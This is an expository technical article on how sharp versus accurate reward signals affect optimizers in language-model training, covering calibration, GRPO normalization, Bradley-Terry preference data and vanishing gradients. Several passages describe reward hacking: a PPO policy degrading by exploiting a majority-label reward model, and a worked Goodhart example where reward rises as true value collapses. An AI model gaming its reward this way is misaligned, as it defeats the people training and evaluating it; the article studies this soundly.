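# Sharp versus accurate reward signals, and what optimizers do with each

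## What makes a reward signal sharp, and what makes it accurate

A reward signal is a score that an optimizer tries to raise. The optimizer may be an algorithm that trains a language model, an auction that sells advertising space, or a company deciding which version of a product to launch. The score may come from a program that checks answers, a model that predicts clicks, or a neural network that imitates human judgment. The score stands in for the *true value* of an option, which is usually too slow or too expensive to measure every time.

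A reward signal can go wrong in two ways. It can be *flat*, giving nearly the same score to options that differ in value, which leaves the optimizer little basis for choosing between them. It can also be *sharp* but inaccurate, with large score differences that reflect something other than value. How much harm either failure does depends on how the optimizer uses the scores, which varies considerably between optimizers.

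### Reward models and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from language-model training. A language model takes a prompt and produces a probability distribution over possible outputs. Researchers who train it with rewards call it a *policy*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to train a policy on human judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. The model then writes pairs of answers, and people mark the one they prefer in each pair. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to score the preferred answer higher, usually under the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to the difference between the two scores. Finally, an algorithm changes the policy to raise its outputs' scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting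 model. This *KL penalty* is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate.

Two properties of a reward model matter here, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define both. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true value does. *Reward variance* is the variance of the scores over outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. For two outputs y and y′ drawn independently from the policy,

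Var[r(y)] = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

so reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two typical outputs. A signal with high reward variance is sharp for that policy. Ranking accuracy involves only the sign of each gap, and a reward model can therefore order every pair correctly with gaps as small as one likes.

Multiplying all scores by c multiplies the reward variance by c², so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that easily separates fluent answers from gibberish may give nearly equal scores to the outputs of a policy that never writes gibberish. Ranking accuracy depends on which pairs are tested, so a figure from a fixed benchmark can mislead if the policy writes quite different outputs. On the benchmark in *RMGAP* (2026), which covers diverse preferences, one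 of the leading reward models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The strongest model picked the best of four responses about 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

"Accurate" can also mean calibrated, as well as correct in ranking. A signal is *calibrated* if the options it gives a score of s have an average true value of s. This applies only when score and value share a scale, as when the score is the probability that an answer is correct. If every score from a calibrated signal is halved, the ranking stays the same but the signal is no longer calibrated.

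### The forecaster who always gives the rain rate

Earlier work on weather forecasting drew these distinctions. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a forecaster well-calibrated if, for every x, it rains on a fraction x of the days on which the forecast was x. A forecaster who knows the long-run frequency of rain and repeats it every day is, in their words, "well-calibrated but clearly useless". At the opposite extreme is a forecaster who gives only 0 or 1 and is always right.

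The meteorologist Allan Murphy listed nine separate attributes of a good forecast. In the summary of that list by CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, sharpness is the tendency to predict extreme values, and a forecast can have it even when it is wrong. Murphy also found, in 1973, a way of splitting a forecaster's error into parts. The error in question is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), so that lower is better. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of the split:

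Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Computing the terms starts with grouping the days by forecast and finding how often it rained in each group. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each forecast and the rain frequency in its group. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's rain frequency and the overall frequency, and it measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty depends only on the weather.

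*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses a toy climate in which it rains every other day. Three of the forecasters below come from that paper, and the reversed forecaster is added here to show the sharp-and-wrong case. Uncertainty is 0.25 for every forecaster.

| Forecaster | Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Variance of forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
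| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Timid | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Reversed | 0% | 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The timid forecaster sorts the days perfectly but is miscalibrated, while the constant forecaster is calibrated but doesn't sort them at all. The reversed forecaster is exactly as sharp as the perfect one. It also has the same resolution, because resolution depends on how the days are grouped, not on how the groups are labeled.

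The formula also shows when sharpness is useful. If a forecaster is calibrated, the rain frequency in each group equals the forecast, so resolution equals the variance of the forecasts and more spread lowers the Brier score. Without calibration, more spread may not lower the score. This is one way to understand the rule that *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed for judging forecasters: maximize sharpness subject to calibration. In that paper's terms, sharpness is a property of the forecasts only, whereas calibration is a joint property of forecasts and events. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extended the rule from full probability distributions to all types of forecast, including single numbers such as a reward, and replaced sharpness with resolution.

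A signal can look right on average and still be wrong about every single case, so the strictness of the calibration test matters a great deal. In one example by Gneiting and colleagues, the quantity to forecast follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on a number μ that is drawn at random each day. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and gives the correct long-run distribution every day, a wider curve centred on zero. A "sign-biased" forecaster gives a curve as narrow as the true one but centres it on −μ, which puts it on the wrong side of zero every day. This forecaster still passes two of the paper's three tests of calibration, including the one that compares the average forecast with the long-run record. It fails only the test of whether outcomes fall below the forecast's p-th percentile p percent of the time.

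Zhu and Ebert, in teaching material on forecast verification, note that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. A meteorologist with a long record of past weather can therefore easily correct the reversed forecaster by inverting its forecasts, but can't correct the constant forecaster. An optimizer, however, normally has no such record. It uses the scores uncorrected, so a reversed score sends it in the wrong direction until somebody measures the true value and notices.

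Calibration and ranking accuracy can also diverge in working reward models, though less dramatically. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models from the benchmark RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tend to be accurate too, but that a model can do well on one measure and not the other. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) studied calibration during training, using a judge's probability that an answer is correct as the reward. The judge was calibrated on answers from four other language models, frozen, and used to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Over the 25,600 answers that the model wrote in each run, the judge's probabilities differed from the observed rate of correct answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, against 14.1 for a rival judge built on the same network. The calibrated judge's average reward never rose above the model's true accuracy. But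 the better reward only partly translated into a better policy, because in some groups of answers both judges gave the policy almost no usable signal.

### What each optimizer takes from the score

*Best-of-n* is the simplest case. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) defines it as drawing n independent outputs from the policy and using a selector to keep the one with the highest score. The result depends only on which output ranks first, so squaring all the (positive) scores or compressing them into a tenth of their range would not change it. This is why the 49% in *RMGAP* is more relevant to best-of-n than the 70%.

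*Policy gradient* methods change the policy itself. In the plain version, each output becomes more likely in proportion to its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds a baseline (often the average reward), and less likely if the advantage is negative. As *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes, subtracting a constant baseline does not affect the gradient, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. Multiplying every reward by 5 makes every update five times larger. Plain policy gradient thus depends on the size of the differences between rewards. Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance makes this kind of training slow, however well the reward ranks the outputs.

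GRPO (group relative policy optimization) removes the dependence on size. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), as a cheaper relative of an older algorithm, PPO, which trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. GRPO instead draws a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in that paper), scores them all, and gives output i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

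GRPO treats a flat group exactly like a sharp one if the relative spacing of the scores is the same. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a short proof. Replacing every reward r with a·r + b, where a is positive, changes the group's mean from m to a·m + b and multiplies its standard deviation by a. Both a and b therefore cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* interprets this division as an adaptive step size.

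The relative spacing of the scores still matters in a group of three or more. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the normalization keeps only the sign of the difference, so the better-scored output gets +1 and the other gets −1 regardless of the size of the gap.

*ViRA* (2026) analyzes a group of twelve outputs in which eleven scores are equal and one is lower by some amount ε. The lower-scoring output gets an advantage of −3.32 for every positive ε, however small, whereas a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets −1. A difference in the fourth decimal place, which may be pure noise, can therefore push the policy about three times as hard as that wrong answer.

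Practical versions of GRPO are not completely indifferent to the scale of the reward. If all the scores in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, so *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the standard deviation for numerical stability. This damps the advantages only when the spread is about as small as the constant. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The indifference to scale also applies only to the reward as a whole. *MO-GRPO* shows that when engineers add two rewards that disagree about a pair of outputs, rescaling the components can reverse which output gets the higher advantage. The ranking usually follows the component with the wider spread.

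The *KL-penalized optimum* describes a destination instead of a procedure. Rafailov and colleagues write the training objective as expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where β sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximizes it is

π(y) = π_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another gets rid of Z. A reward gap of size d between two outputs multiplies the odds between them by exp(d/β). With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 20, while a gap of 0.01 raises them by about 10%. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt again has no effect, but the size of the differences enters through an exponential. A real training run may stop well short of this optimum.

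None of these methods uses the absolute level of the score, but advertising auctions do. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes platforms that predict how likely a user is to click an ad and base their bids on the prediction. A model that ranks the ads perfectly but doubles every probability leads its owner to overbid. Calibration in the forecaster's sense protects anyone who relies on the score's absolute level. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that when someone repeatedly makes the choice that would be best if the forecasts were true, their regret exactly equals the calibration error, provided that the error is measured by their own losses.

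### Three outputs and three signals

To compare the optimizers, suppose a policy can produce three outputs, A, B and C, with true values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. They are equally likely at the start, so the average true value is 0.60. The penalty β is 0.1.

The *exact* signal scores each output at its true value. The *flat* signal scores A, B and C at 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59, which puts them in the right order but barely separates them. The *reversed* signal scores them at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.95, which puts every pair in the wrong order. Reward variance is 0.06 for the exact signal, 0.037 for the reversed one and 0.00007 for the flat one. Someone who looked only at sharpness would rate the reversed signal nearly as good as the exact one.

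The KL-penalized optimum gives each output a probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by β. For the exact signal, the exponentials are exp(9), exp(6) and exp(3), or about 8,103, 403 and 20. The probabilities are therefore 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%, and the average true value is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.047 × 0.6 + 0.002 × 0.3, or about 0.88. The flat signal gives exp(6.1), exp(6.0) and exp(5.9), so the probabilities are 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%, and the average hardly changes, at 0.62. The reversed signal puts 96% of the probability on C, the worst output, and the average falls to 0.32.

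The table adds the other optimizers. The advantages are for a group that contains each output once, with the group average as the baseline. The best-of-n column shows the average true value of the selected output when n is 4.

| Signal | Plain policy gradient: advantages of A, B, C | GRPO: advantages of A, B, C | Best of 4: average true value | KL-penalized optimum: average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
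| Exact | +0.30, 0, −0.30 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Flat | +0.01, 0, −0.01 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reversed | −0.18, −0.08, +0.27 | −0.95, −0.43, +1.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Best-of-n and GRPO give the same results with the exact signal and the flat one. With the flat signal, advantages are 30 times smaller, so plain policy gradient would need a learning rate 30 times higher to learn as fast. The KL-penalized optimum also depends on the scale of the scores. The flat scores are the exact scores shrunk towards 0.60 by a factor of 30, so dividing β by 30 would restore the 0.88. No positive rescaling corrects the reversed signal, and a lower β or a larger n only moves the policy closer to C.

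The example illustrates an asymmetry between the two failures but does not prove it. Its scores contain no noise, which favours the flat signal. If each score had a random error of 0.02, the exact signal would keep its order, but the flat one would often lose it, and GRPO would then scale the error up to full size. The reversed signal is also an extreme case, since few reward models get every pair wrong.

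When a sharp signal has milder errors, the result depends on which responses it misorders. Suppose it swaps the scores of A and B, so that A gets 0.6, B gets 0.9 and C keeps 0.3. It orders two of the three pairs correctly, close to the 70% in *RMGAP*, but the KL-penalized optimum has an average true value of 0.61, practically the same as for the flat signal. A signal that swaps B and C instead also orders two of the three pairs correctly, yet its average is 0.87, almost as high as with the true scores. With stronger optimization, at a β of 0.01, the average rises to 0.77 for the flat signal and 0.90 for the signal that swaps B and C. It is only 0.60 for the signal that swaps A and B, because nearly all the probability has gone to B.

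## How preference data set the size of reward differences

The last example used made-up scores. A working reward model usually gets the size of its score differences from people's choices, by way of the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Rearranging gives

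r(a) − r(b) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

The reward gap between two responses is therefore the log-odds that the first is preferred to the second. An even split gives a gap of 0, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Engineers fit the rewards by minimizing the average of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the comparisons in their data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that such data determine only the differences between rewards, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

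### Agreement and importance

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ in a single respect. In one set, the difference is neat formatting, and 99% of raters prefer the neater answer. In another set, one answer avoids a factual error, and 60% prefer that answer. The reward gap is ln(99/1), about 4.6, for the formatting and ln(60/40), about 0.4, for the correct fact.

The 60% could arise because one rater in five spots the error and the others choose at random (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). The reward gap would then be 0.4 whether the error was in the spelling of a name or the safe dose of a drug. A reward model with these gaps is calibrated to choices, because when it predicts 60%, 60% of raters choose that answer. It can still be badly wrong about value, because it is sharp where raters agree, and raters may agree on differences that matter little.

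*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer as having a utility equal to its reward r plus random noise, and the rater picks the answer with the higher utility. Bradley-Terry assumes that the noise has the same spread in every comparison, so that spread becomes the unit for measuring reward differences. A large gap in reward can therefore mean either that the answers differ greatly in value or that raters perceive a small difference very reliably.

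Few real comparisons isolate one trait. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer, and more cautious. The label does not record which of these traits decided the choice.

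How much the imbalance between 4.6 and 0.4 matters depends on the optimizer. When β is 1, the KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds of neat formatting by 99 and the odds of correctness by 1.5. When β is 0.1, the factors are about 10²⁰ and 58. If the policy can produce both traits together, strong optimization leads to responses that have both.

GRPO may first favor neatness at the expense of correctness. A group of four answers might include one that is neat and correct, one that is only neat, one that is only correct, and one that is neither. If the reward differences for the two traits add, the rewards are 5.0, 4.6, 0.4 and 0, and the advantages are +1.08, +0.91, −0.91 and −1.08. The neat but wrong answer becomes more likely and the correct but plain one less likely. Correctness accounts for most of the reward spread within a group only once nearly all answers are neat. GRPO then scales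 up the small reward difference to produce advantages about as large as those from neatness earlier.

### Unanimous labels

If a share p of raters prefers answer a, the slope of the average loss with respect to the gap z is σ(z) − p. Training widens the gap while σ(z) is below p and stops when the two are equal, which happens when z equals the log-odds of p. When all raters agree, p is 1 and σ(z) never reaches it, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. The slope does shrink as the gap grows, to −0.01 at a gap of 4.6 and about −0.00005 at a gap of 10. The final gap then depends on how long training lasts, on any penalty for large parameters, and on the other comparisons the same parameters have to fit. If a dataset has only one label per pair, every pair is unanimous, and the gaps stay moderate only if the network has to treat similar pairs alike and their labels conflict.

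Majority voting adds to the problem because it records a three-to-two vote as if it were unanimous. Fang and colleagues used datasets with several votes per pair to train one Bradley-Terry model on vote shares and another on majority labels, and the majority labels produced larger gaps. With a one-billion-parameter network and the MultiPref dataset, majority labels raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 44.7% to 58.6% compared with vote shares. But they worsened the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.31, when a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. With an eight-billion-parameter network, majority labels lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 69.0% and worsened the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.24.

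The same researchers then optimized a small policy against each reward model and scored the results with a stronger one, UltraRM-13b. Under best-of-n, the reward models trained on vote shares and on majority labels did about equally well. Under PPO, where the size of the reward gaps also matters, the policy trained on the majority-label model soon deteriorated through reward hacking. This is plausibly because the KL penalty was the same in all runs, so larger gaps outweighed it more easily, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. UltraRM-13b was also trained on preference data, so this test cannot detect errors it shares with the reward models being tested.

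### Raters who want different things

A 60% share can also mean that raters have conflicting interests. Suppose a change to an answer benefits 60 out of 100 raters by 1 unit each and harms the other 40 by 10 units each. If they all vote in their own interest, the change wins 60% of the vote, and a reward model that predicts the vote perfectly gives it a gap of +0.4. But its average value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. The gap has the wrong sign because votes record which answer each rater prefers, not how strongly they prefer it.

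Disagreement among raters can also flatten the rewards. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three rewards can reproduce this cycle, and if each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. The optimizer then gets the same signal as it would for three equally good answers, even though every rater has a clear favourite.

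*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) calls the missing information about raters "hidden context". Its reward models predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution can reveal that raters disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes using several reward functions, without needing to know which rater belongs to which group. The set is calibrated if the share of reward functions (by weight) that score one answer above another matches the share of raters who prefer that answer. Each function leads to a different policy, so somebody still has to decide which policy to use for whom.

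### Calibration of existing reward models

Bradley-Terry training aims at calibration to raters' choices, whereas most benchmarks test reward models against answers that the benchmark's designers have marked as correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* used RewardBench 2, in which each prompt comes with four answers, one of them correct. The researchers tested the Bradley-Terry models on the benchmark's leaderboard and left out a category of prompts with several correct answers. They turned the four rewards into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

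P(answer i is best) = exp(r_i) / [exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4)].

For example, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The paper's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, which works only if r already stands for a positive utility. The researchers pooled the probabilities from all prompts, sorted them into ten bins of equal width, and computed the *expected calibration error*, which resembles the calibration error in Murphy's formula but averages absolute differences instead of squared ones.

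The models' ranking by calibration error matched their overall leaderboard ranking more closely than it matched their ranking in any single category. The category matches were closest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The paper suggests this may be because safety and relevance are matters of degree, whereas one small slip can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong, so the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether the answer is correct.

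A model that gave all four answers the same reward, like the forecaster who always predicts the same chance of rain, would have zero calibration error on this test. It would assign each answer a 25% chance of being correct, and exactly 25% of the answers are correct.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is. Its models, trained from Qwen3 networks with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, had calibration errors below 0.1 on the pairs in RewardBench. But the paper had already excluded settings with an error above 0.05 on validation data, and the smaller network's predictions clustered around 50%, where low error is easy to achieve.

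*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) found a much larger error, 26.7%, for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter language model used as a judge. That model was 69.6% accurate. A reward model that predicts a probability for each quality rating had an error of 10.6% and was 81.0% accurate, and a version tuned further had an error of 5.2% and was 90.9% accurate. These errors are not directly comparable with those in *RewardUQ*, because they are for rating an answer as bad, normal or good, while those are for choosing the better of two answers. A good benchmark result also does not guarantee a good policy after training.

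### Keeping preferences out of training

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes a general case for learning calibrated probabilities first and applying preferences afterwards. Suppose a filter checks answers for harm, and missing a harmful answer is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. With calibrated probabilities, the best rule is to block an answer if its probability of harm is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

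Alternatively, engineers can give errors on harmful answers nine times the weight during training. In theory, this raises the 5% score to 32% and the 30% score to 79%, and a cut-off at 50% leads to the same decisions. In practice, training also includes penalties on complexity, which pull scores towards the middle and don't scale with the weights. In the extreme case, both answers get nearly the same score and no cut-off can separate them. If the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error changes, the owner of the calibrated filter only has to move the cut-off.

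Gans's theorem generalizes the example. Under certain conditions, building preferences into training pulls the learned probabilities towards their average, which makes them less informative. Someone who can choose an action after seeing a probability is never worse off, on average, with more informative probabilities. Training without preferences is therefore at least as good for every decision problem of this kind. This justifies the rule of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration by its effect on decisions.

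The main condition is that building in preferences lowers the marginal value of learning more. Weights of 1 and 1/9 satisfy it, but weights of 9 and 1, which have the same ratio, do not, because larger weights also make learning more rewarding overall. Gans also shows that the conclusion can reverse if it takes people effort to work out and apply the right threshold themselves.

Rater choices combine a belief about which answer is correct with a view of how much correctness matters relative to other qualities. Gans would keep these two separate. Gans finds that reinforcement learning from human feedback helps when the objective is stable and matches true quality, but can amplify the error when the learned reward is misaligned.

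In the formatting example, suppose that a policy can write either a neat, wrong answer or a plain, correct one. A correct answer has a value of 1 and a wrong one 0. The policy starts by choosing each half the time, so the average reward is 2.5 and the average value is 0.5. At the KL-penalized optimum with β = 2, the average reward rises to 4.1 and the average value falls to 0.11. With β = 1, the reward is 4.5 and the value is about 0.01. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

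Separate predictors of correctness and formatting would let engineers decide for themselves how much weight to give each. The theorem does not guarantee that this would stop a policy from finding errors in the predictors, because it applies to people who act on forecasts, not to optimizers that search for high ones.

### Graded feedback

Another remedy is to ask raters how much better an answer is. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, criticize three common ways of adding such grades to Bradley-Terry training, all of which use numbers that engineers pick by hand. The developers of Llama 2 subtracted a margin from the gap between the two answers' rewards before computing the loss, for instance 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better", so that stronger grades required wider gaps. Another method multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on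 the grade. A third treats the grades as vote shares, such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, which is equivalent to setting target gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

Even crude weights can help when raters' interests conflict. If the 60 readers who gain a little say "slightly better" (weight 1) and the 40 who lose a lot say "significantly worse" (weight 3), the weighted vote is 60 to 120. The reward difference becomes ln(60/120), or about −0.7, and now has the right sign.

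Afsharrad and colleagues learn the numbers from data instead of setting them by hand. Their model divides the range of possible reward gaps with thresholds, and the probability of a grade is the chance that the gap plus noise falls between two neighbouring thresholds. For example, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, a gap of 1 gives a 27% chance of "much better", 35% of "slightly better", 20% of "about equal" and 18% of one of the two worse grades. On new data, the model's prediction was within one grade of the rater's about 85% of the time, and the model matched or beat the hand-set methods on benchmarks. Gaps can still grow without limit, however. If the model already places every training example between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further, so training still needs a penalty on their size.

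Whether grades change the reward gaps depends on what raters mean by them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) assumes that grades, read as probabilities, average to the share of people who prefer the answer, and proves that they then have a statistical advantage over yes-or-no labels. Under that assumption, grades measure agreement with less noise, but the gaps in the formatting example would still be 4.6 and 0.4. If raters used grades to express importance instead, the gaps would change, except for an error that the rater overlooked.

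### Variance-aware reward models

Fang and colleagues address disagreement by predicting two numbers for each answer, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability that a rater prefers a to b becomes

P(a preferred to b) = Φ([r(a) − r(b)] / √[s(a)² + s(b)²]),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A 60% share may now reflect a mean gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or a gap of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish between these cases, since multiplying every r and s by the same number changes none of the probabilities.

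The solution is to add two *anchors*, fixed quality thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, with labels for whether an answer exceeds each. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 50% chance of exceeding the upper one. On the bell curve, the lower threshold is then one standard deviation below the mean, and the upper threshold is at the mean. The mean is therefore 1 and the standard deviation is 2. The researchers took their anchor labels from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges.

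With the eight-billion-parameter network and MultiPref, anchors from Skywork raised RewardBench accuracy from 72.6% for plain Bradley-Terry to 82.9%, and improved the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.15. Predicting a variance without anchors gave an accuracy of 78.3% and a Brier score of 0.18. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, accuracy rose only from 87.1% to 88.0%. Some of the improvement may be knowledge passed on from Skywork, which scores 93.1% alone. That cannot be the whole explanation, because anchors from the smaller DeepSeek judge produced a model with 83.1% accuracy on MultiPref, above the judge's own 81.7%.

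The models with anchors also performed best in best-of-n and remained stable under PPO, while the variance model without anchors deteriorated as quickly as the one trained on majority labels. Subtracting a multiple of s from each answer's mean reward improved best-of-n selection further, because it favors an answer whose score raters would agree on over one with a slightly higher but disputed score.

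## A perfectly ranked reward that teaches slowly

Engineers often choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy on a benchmark, assuming that better rankings produce better policies. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made an early challenge to this assumption in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to answer ambiguous factual questions, with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They trained the reward models for different numbers of steps to get a range of accuracies. Reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies.

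The evidence was weak because the judges that scored the finished policies could easily have scored the wrong policy higher. They were right on 70%, 78% and 71% of test cases for the three qualities, barely better than the best reward models under test, which were right on 69%, 77% and 70%. Chen and colleagues suspected overfitting, but they also noticed that for relevance and completeness the most successful reward model gave more variable scores than the most accurate one.

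Variability is central to the explanation that Razin and colleagues at Princeton presented at NeurIPS in 2025. In the earlier example with three outputs, the flat signal ranked every pair correctly, but its advantages under plain policy gradient were 30 times smaller than the exact signal's. The Princeton group proved a similar result for language models in general, then looked for the effect in real training runs.

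### Why the gradient vanishes

For a single prompt, the policy gradient is

E[(r(y) − V) · ∇ln π(y)],

where V is the average reward and ∇ln π(y) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make answer y more likely. An answer with a reward close to V contributes almost nothing. An answer with a reward far from V could contribute more, but if the reward variance is low, the policy seldom writes such an answer, so it gets little weight in the average.

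To make this precise, Razin and colleagues pick a cut-off c. Answers with rewards within c of V contribute at most 2LJ·c to the gradient. Here L is the length of an answer in tokens, and J limits how strongly the parameters affect the raw scores that the network gives to possible next tokens. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining answers have a total probability of at most Var/c², so they contribute at most 4LJM·Var/c², where M limits the size of the rewards. Lowering c shrinks one limit and raises the other. Setting c to (M·Var)^(1/3) gives

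size of the gradient ≤ 6LJ · (M·Var)^(1/3).

Both limits rely on softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Softmax caps how strongly any one token can push the parameters, so a rare answer can't make up for its rarity with an enormous push.

Suppose a policy writes a brilliant answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. The reward separates the brilliant answer from the rest as sharply as possible, but its variance is only about 0.0001, and the policy learns almost nothing from it.

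The basic result comes from an earlier paper led by Razin, *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). It showed that the gradient on a flat prompt vanishes whether the average reward is high or low, so a policy that fails a prompt every time gets as little guidance as one that has mastered it. The same holds for PPO. Adam, the standard algorithm for applying gradients, doesn't help a flat prompt because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, in which that prompt's contribution remains negligible next to the others.

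A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow. A ball near the top of a hill also starts on a gentle slope, and it soon picks up speed. Ruling this out is the new part of the 2025 proof. The reward variance can grow only as the policy changes, and the policy changes slowly because the variance is low. In symbols, the variance grows at a rate of at most 24L²J²·Var^(4/3). Solving this inequality shows that the variance cannot take off before a time of 1/(8L²J²·Var₀^(1/3)), where Var₀ is the starting variance averaged over the training prompts. The time t needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount γ therefore satisfies

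t ≥ C · Var₀^(−1/3),

where C depends on γ, the strength of the KL penalty, L and J. The bound holds for the true value as well as for the reward, because a policy whose parameters have hardly moved still writes nearly the same answers.

If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The actual delay can be much longer than that. For example, multiplying every reward by 0.001 lowers the variance by a factor of a million, so the minimum time grows by a factor of 100. But without a KL penalty, every update also becomes 1,000 times smaller, so training takes exactly 1,000 times longer. A tighter bound holds for a simplified "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. This bound grows as Var₀^(−1/2), which gives the full factor of 1,000.

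The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates each gradient from a few samples. The factor J could also grow during training and offset some of the delay. *MMR1* (2025) complements the result with a lower bound on improvement under REINFORCE, the original policy gradient algorithm. The expected improvement in reward on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance, though true value may not improve with it.

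### Wrong about 98% of pairs, and faster

The time bound does not involve ranking accuracy at all, which allows Razin and colleagues to construct an extreme comparison. Suppose a tabular policy can write 100 different answers to a prompt, and let y* be one of the good ones. A *faint* reward model puts all 100 answers in the right order but squeezes their scores into an interval of width 1/T. A *spiked* reward model gives y* a score of 1 and gives the other 99 answers scores near zero, in reverse order. The times needed to raise the true value by γ are then

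faint: t ≥ constant · T,
spiked: t ≤ constant / π₀(y*),

where π₀(y*) is the probability of y* at the start. T can be as large as one likes, so the faint model can be arbitrarily slow. The upper limit for the spiked model also requires that the KL penalty is not too strong. There are 4,950 pairs of answers, and the spiked model can be right only about the 99 that include y*, so its accuracy is at most 2%.

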